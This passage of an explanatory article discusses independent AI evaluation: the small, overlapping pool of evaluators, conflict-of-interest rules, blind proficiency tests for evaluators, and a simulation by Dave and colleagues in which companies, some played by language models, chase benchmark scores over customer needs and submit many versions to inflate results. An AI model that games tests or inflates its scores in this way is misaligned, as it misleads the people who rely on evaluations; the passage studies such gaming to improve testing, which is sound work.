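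Any of these plans could fail for lack of people. Stein and colleagues' plan alone would need hundreds of public staff, but Kalkar and colleagues describe the current pool of evaluators as small and overlapping heavily with the staff and contractors of the leading AI companies. They cite a warning that evaluators and developers often share friends and ideas about which risks matter, which could produce a "monoculture". Even an evaluator with no financial stake might then overlook a danger that none of their colleagues takes seriously.

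The usual protections against conflicts of interest make the shortage of evaluators worse. Brundage and colleagues want people to wait before moving between AI companies and auditors. Kalkar and colleagues endorse barring people from evaluating a company if they or their close relatives own shares in it. Many of the engineers who understand frontier models best have received shares from their employers. The rules are sensible, but a country that adopts them before training more evaluators will have fewer people to do the audits.

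Testing AI also requires more than technical skill. A team assessing an AI tutor needs someone who understands classrooms, and an accessibility test should involve disabled people. Both proposals would let several specialist firms form a team.

Nobody yet certifies AI evaluators, so buyers can't easily tell which ones are skilled. Kalkar and colleagues suggest copying forensic laboratories, which sometimes give analysts test samples with known answers. Organisers could mix such cases into an evaluator's ordinary work without identifying them, to see how carefully people work when they don't know they're being checked. Evaluating a frontier model takes much longer than analysing a forensic sample, so each evaluator could complete only a few such tests.

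### A simulated market for AI tests

Researchers can't rerun the AI industry under different testing rules, so Dave and colleagues built a computer simulation of it. The simulation includes six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, a news outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. In each of 40 simulated months, the companies divide their budgets among research, safety and product development. Language models play the companies, the regulator and the funders in some runs, while fixed rules make those decisions in others.

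Each company has a level of ability in reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work (carrying out tasks with some independence). A benchmark's score, apart from random error, is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=1}^{6} w_k c_k$$

Here cₖ is the company's ability in area k and wₖ is the weight that the benchmark gives that area. Customers have their own weights, which reflect their needs. The companies don't know a benchmark's exact weights and must infer them from their scores. If the benchmarks emphasise reasoning but customers need better communication, a company can rise on the leaderboard while its customers gain little.

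The main experiment compared public benchmarks with private ones. Dave and colleagues assumed that the private questions would weight abilities slightly differently from the public ones. Suppose a company scores 0.5 for knowledge and 0.7 for reasoning, and a public medical test weights them at 0.65 and 0.35. The company scores 0.57 on that test. If the private questions weight the two abilities equally, it scores 0.60, even though it hasn't become any better at medicine.

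Switching from public to private benchmarks narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks in the runs with language models and 9 of 13 in the runs with fixed rules, but widened it on the rest. In both sets of runs, for example, the gap widened on a test of clinical reasoning because the private questions gave more credit for general reasoning, in which the companies had invested heavily. The private tests for AI described earlier may therefore be harder to game but still fail to measure what their users care about.

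That conclusion depends on the assumed weights, and Dave and colleagues did not check whether any real benchmark behaves this way. The simulation helps find the companies' final abilities but adds nothing after that, because multiplying those abilities by the change in weights predicts the direction of every result. The same calculation with the companies' starting abilities gets three benchmarks wrong, because it leaves out how the companies respond to the tests. Four of the 13 results reversed when Dave and colleagues counted only the customers who care most about safety.

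In a smaller experiment that bears more directly on who should pay for testing, the evaluator became a business that charged companies to submit models. A company could submit up to ten versions in a round and keep the best score, and paying companies got early information about new benchmarks. If ten versions are equally good, the top score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high by chance.

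In the two runs with language models, the gap between scores and satisfaction widened slightly and average spending on safety fell slightly. But even if the new arrangement had no effect, the gap would widen in both runs a quarter of the time. The largest companies gained market power in simulations where fixed rules determined decisions and lost it in those where language models made them, but neither result was statistically reliable. The experiment changed several things at once, so even a clear result wouldn't have shown whether fees, repeated submissions or early access caused the harm.

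Dave and colleagues offer the simulation as a way to find ideas worth testing, not as a forecast. They can't check it properly against the real market because nobody can observe companies' true abilities or customers' true satisfaction. The simulated regulator can order an audit, but the researchers have only outlined a study of whether audits make companies keep their safety promises. They did not compare auditors assigned to companies with auditors the companies choose, or paying auditors from a common fund with having companies pay them directly.
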